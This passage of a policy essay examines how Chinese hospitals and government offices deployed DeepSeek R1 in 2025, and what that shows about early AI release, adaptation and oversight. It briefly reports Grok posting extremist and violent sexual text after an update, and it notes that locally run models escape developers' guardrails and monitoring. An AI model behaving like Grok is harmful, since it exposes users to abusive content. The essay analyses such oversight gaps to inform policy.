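These are the earliest dated examples, and earlier ones may exist. The first column shows how quickly the first known adopter moved, which is little evidence of how quickly the rest did. China has nearly 40,000 hospitals, so at least one would probably install a new model within weeks even if most were slow to adopt it.

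The second column makes the critics look slower than they were, because a commentary in *JAMA* has to pass through editors, while a hospital can post a notice in an afternoon. Chen and Zhang raised questions about accountability and regulation as early as day 34, in a paper that otherwise favoured the installations.

The dates of the rules are also weak evidence of how well they protected anyone. Two binding rules were older than R1, but one applied only in a single district and the other only to online care.

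The last column is useful because it measures how long offices ran the model without national guidance, which was 244 days for Longgang. But the possible harm depends on how an office used the model during that time. An office that drafted ten decisions every working day with a model that gets one in 50 wrong would produce about 1,650 drafts in 244 days, 33 of them wrong. About three of those errors would reach residents if officials caught nine in ten, and all 33 would if officials had stopped checking. The lag would be the same for an office that never opened the program and so harmed nobody.

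### How large a step was R1?

OpenAI's argument for early release depends on new systems arriving in modest steps. R1 doubled V3's score on a mathematics exam but fixed only a few more software bugs. Researchers at Tsinghua University later argued that even the gain in reasoning was smaller than it looked. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2025), quotes the lead author as saying that the training method behind R1 and similar models "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve". If so, the training made V3 more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, which is a modest step even though a clerk would notice the difference.

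The bigger jump was in access, since R1 was the first model near the American frontier that a Chinese district could run itself.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why access can change so abruptly. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, she writes, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which people can see what is coming and prepare.

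OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, so the buffer before R1 was about four months. Toner is concerned with attackers, and her examples of preparation include helping power companies improve their cybersecurity and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a labour office could also use a buffer to collect fifty old arbitration cases and have a test ready for the first model it was allowed to run.

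That required somebody to expect the model. Toner lists better forecasting among the ways to lengthen a buffer, and the forecasting here seems to have been poor. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), even China's leaders appeared surprised by what Chinese developers had achieved. So the first condition held fairly well for capability but badly for access, and OpenAI's essay hardly distinguishes the two.

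### Did anyone have time to learn?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect the slow part to come after installation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that powerful technologies take decades to change an economy because people and organisations change slowly. Their main example is electric power, whose effect on productivity was still hard to find nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factory layouts and reorganised the work. A hospital that adds a chat window to its old record system is probably at a similar early stage.

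A follow-up in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology puts the point as "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how many people use a system, for how long and for what. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model. Almost a year after OpenAI added models of this kind to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users opened one on any given day.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users, and that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They also think two months is too short for people to even begin the hard part, which is changing how they work.

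That last point applies to most of the evidence from China's rush. The counts of cities and hospitals date from February and March 2025, when almost nobody could have reorganised their work around R1. Later evidence suggests many never did, since four fifths of the medical professionals in one survey had never used DeepSeek for clinical notes.

Most institutions therefore had time between installing the model and depending on it, but many probably wasted that time. A doctor who never opens R1 doesn't find out that it leaves conditions out of a diagnosis. An institution learns most when a small group uses the model on real work and checks everything, as Futian's arbitration office may have done. On the available evidence, using the model too little hindered learning more often than relying on it too soon. Reliance is harder to see from outside, though, so this could be wrong for particular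 departments.

### A private copy sends nothing back

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what learning from a technology requires. They define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from an AI capability while taking as given that it exists and how far it has spread. Society has to go through a cycle:

1. People identify a risk and work out how the system could cause harm.
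2. They look for possible responses and compare them.
3. They put a response in place and measure whether it works, which starts the cycle again.

Each round needs information about where people use the system and what goes wrong. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that AI companies could report usage statistics and that governments should set up incident reporting systems. But a company can only report the usage it can see, and DeepSeek can't see what happens on a private copy.

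If R1 regularly confused the old and new versions of the rule on injury compensation, DeepSeek might notice the pattern in its own service's records after a few hundred complaints and correct the model for everyone using that service. Each owner of a private copy would have to find the error separately, unless someone collected and compared their reports.

The missing link to the developer also affects deliberate misuse, where the stakes can be far higher than in a labour office. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a capable model runs on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect its use in weapons development or enforce its safety guardrails.

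A service run by the developer would not have solved the whole problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation needs to learn is unwritten, and that privacy concerns stop organisations from sharing data with AI companies. Hospitals installed private copies because of those privacy concerns. If R1 had been available only through DeepSeek's servers, many hospitals would have sent no patient records, and DeepSeek would have learned little about medicine from them.

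The episode undermines this condition most. Slower installation would not have fixed the problem, because a hospital's private copy sends nothing back even if the hospital tests it for a year before installing it. A shared provincial model, which the October guidelines recommend, would fix part of the problem.

### Taking a model back

A company that runs its own model can withdraw it. In 2025, an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent sexual text for hours. Its owner took it down briefly and then restored it, as the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts. Because the company controlled the model centrally, the bad update reached every user at once, but the company could also stop the failure everywhere.

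DeepSeek can't do either to a hospital's private copy. If it found a dangerous fault in R1, it could publish corrected weights and a warning, but each owner would have to notice the warning, download several hundred gigabytes, repeat any tests and restart the service. Some owners of all-in-one machines could not update the model without new hardware. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which means making a system available to more people step by step, as a way to gain time, but this no longer works once anyone can copy the weights.

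Hospitals do benefit from having their own copy of the model, because it stays the same after testing unless they change it. The developer of an online service can alter its model overnight without the hospital's approval.

Governments could try to control who holds such models, but this would take great effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Model weights require no comparable ingredient that inspectors could track, and a server running the model looks like any other office server.

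In practice the fourth condition held in 2025, because most offices had not reorganised their work around R1 and could still switch it off.

### What critics can claim

Critics of early release have good evidence that institutions installed DeepSeek before checking it. Leading hospitals reported a test before launch for only about a third of their installations, and most of the published research came after launch.

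The speed is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation, and no rush to adopt it haphazardly. By early March, at least 300 Chinese hospitals were reportedly using DeepSeek for diagnosis or decision support. Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about installation, but they may have been right that consequential use was not spreading quickly.

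"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that safety concerns would slow adoption in medicine, partly through regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices. R1 largely avoided such regulation in China because it handles only text. The paper illustrates why testing matters with a tool that the American software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Chinese hospitals that claimed 90% accuracy or more in their own tests may have made similar mistakes, and nobody outside the hospitals can check.

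Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that countries have little reason to race towards careless adoption, because accidents hurt the country that allowed them. The rivalry between Chinese cities shows a weakness in this reasoning. An official who announces a first for the city gets the credit that week, while a patient may be harmed a year later, perhaps after the official has moved to another post.

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, objects that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that many of them don't wait for their institution to adopt it. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.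 The two surveys probably asked about different things, so a doctor who looks up a drug interaction might count in only one. But the gap is so large that neither figure should settle the dispute.

Patients can also bypass the hospital. Thorbecke's column quotes the *JAMA* commentary on patients who bring treatment plans from DeepSeek to an appointment and insist that the doctor follow them. Doctors would have to deal with this even if their hospital had a perfect testing procedure or had never installed DeepSeek. Low use of installed systems does less to weaken this part of the critics' case than any other.

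### What defenders can reply

Defenders of early release can start by pointing out that officials and hospitals nearly always described R1 as an assistant to the person making the decision. How much this protects anyone depends on whether that person checks R1's output.

They can add that no serious harm has come to light. That would be stronger evidence if someone had looked for harm systematically. If reviewers compared 3,000 discharge summaries with the original files and found no dangerous error, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. No Chinese hospital has published such a review. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, which makes that harm much harder to trace than the harm from smoking.

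The speed of the official response is a better argument. China issued guidelines within nine months of R1's release, though they had no penalties. That was quick compared with smoking, which societies took decades to act on after its dangers were widely understood. It was also quick compared with the car, to which Altman and Pachocki liken AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the car's first decades nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

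Some protection was also in place before R1. Bernardi and colleagues sort responses by where they interrupt the path to harm, and Chinese examples exist for each:

- **Avoiding the dangerous use.** The 2022 rules stop AI from writing prescriptions in online care.
- **Defending against harm when people do use the system.** Futian makes a named official confirm what the software produces.
- **Remedying harm that has happened.** A patient can sue the hospital under the Civil Code.

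Futian may be the best evidence in this episode for OpenAI's argument. The district had used a weaker model and then written its guardian rules before R1 arrived, which is the order of events that early release is supposed to produce. But no source shows that experience with the first model led to the rules, and officials could have written them out of general concern about AI.

The defenders' most important claim is that learning on a weak model is better than starting unprepared with a strong one. How far this holds depends on what people learn. Knowing that R1 mixes up two compensation rules is useless once the office replaces R1, but some lessons apply to any model: somebody must be responsible for each decision, the search program needs current documents, and the agent should ask before it overwrites a file. Futian's limited trial of agents in 2026 might reflect these more general lessons.

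### If hardly anyone used it

Ding's view that adoption was shallow complicates this debate. He opens his newsletter, ChinAI, with a Chinese saying about a man who buys a fine wooden box and returns the pearls that came in it. The saying fits buyers who paid for a server and neglected its software.

Ding reports that sellers said hospitals often invited them to demonstrate a machine to the leadership, who then asked no questions. This suggests that the leaders did not intend to treat patients with it, since people who do usually have questions. Ding adds that small hospitals' computer systems were often too old to connect to the machine.

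If he is right, the lack of documented harm is weak evidence for early release, because a model that nobody uses can't injure anyone. The lack of use also weakens the critics' case, since their fears mostly concern doctors and officials who act on the model's answers. On this view, the episode showed that most institutions would install a model before they knew how well it worked, but it gave little evidence about what happens when they depend on one.

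This is the most convincing of the three positions for 2025 as a whole, but it fits some places badly. Xi Wei's and Li Xiaoming's districts had working systems, and by 2026 Futian's software was routing most of its complaints. A national average of low use can hide a few hundred offices where the model matters a lot, and those are the offices where someone would get hurt. The AI Futures Project makes a related objection to counting hours of use. By its reasoning, a government employee could take a bad tariff rate from a chatbot in one short session and affect a whole economy. Similarly, a doctor who consults R1 twice a year could do so on the two hardest cases.

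### Slow progress and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with OpenAI partly about what will give society time to adapt. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI counts on AI itself improving gradually, so that people learn "while the stakes are relatively low". Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time even if the models improve very fast, because institutions such as hospitals and offices will take years to absorb them.

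Suppose a permit desk takes two years to get from installing a model to relying on it. If models improve slowly, the clerks end up relying on something close to what they tested, but if models improve quickly, the one they tested will have been replaced by one they barely know. Futian had agents that could work through a licence application 410 days after R1's release, and DeepSeek released V4 after 459 days. An office that left its first model unused through 2025 avoided R1's errors but had gained no experience by the time agents arrived.

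A developer can choose to slow progress by holding a model back, and governments can agree to slow it, as Altman and Pachocki have proposed, but nobody chose the delays inside Chinese hospitals. They came from old computers, a lack of trained staff and servers that could handle only a few dozen long conversations. These obstacles prevented harm, but they had nothing to do with whether the model was safe. A better interface or a cheaper chip would remove them without anyone checking the model's answers.

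Narayanan and Kapoor concede that gradual access no longer slows adoption as it did with the internet. In the 1990s, people waited for computers to get cheaper, tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and had some practice before they bought their own connection. New AI capabilities now reach everyone at once, so people have to decide about them immediately. R1 put organisations in the same position, because a county hospital could download the same files on the same evening as the best hospital in Shanghai.

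It is unclear how much longer the remaining delays will last. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is unusually easy to fit into existing work, because people can ask it for help much as a lawyer asks a paralegal. It also expects companies that build AI to adopt their own systems quickly, since they have the skills and face little regulation. If so, capabilities could improve faster while hospitals stay slow to adopt them, and each hospital would face a larger jump when it did adopt a new system. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, grants that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The slow uptake of R1 is equally consistent with a long, gradual transition and the early stage of a faster one.

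Slow adoption also delays protection. Altman wants people to use AI models rapidly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as the models get better at hacking. A hospital that takes three years to adopt a drafting tool may take as long to adopt a security tool, while attackers can use new models without waiting for a committee's approval. Toner accepts that a buffer could be too short to prepare if AI advances very quickly, and says she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

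### Does it apply outside China?

Chinese officials had unusual reasons to install R1, because their superiors praised AI and cities competed to be first. Thorbecke adds that the more Xi Jinping signals that AI is important, the less likely people are to question it in public. These pressures probably made installation faster, criticism quieter and use shallower than they would have been in many other countries.

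Elsewhere, employees may adopt AI before their employers do. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. No one announces such use or counts the cities where it happens, so a table of adoption lags would omit it. It may also be riskier in one respect, because an employee who uses a chatbot without permission has no guardian and is unlikely to report its mistakes.

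The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has also embraced AI, but more slowly and carefully. It uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect. Yet it employs 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. A hospital can adopt a lot of AI and keep the specialists who can tell when it is wrong. The Mayo Clinic has more money and expertise than most hospitals, but so did many of the Chinese hospitals that installed R1 with little published testing.

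A hospital board in any country could feel the pressure to look modern too. A hospital in Ohio that downloads R1 would face all the same technical problems as one in Guangzhou, because both get the same weights.
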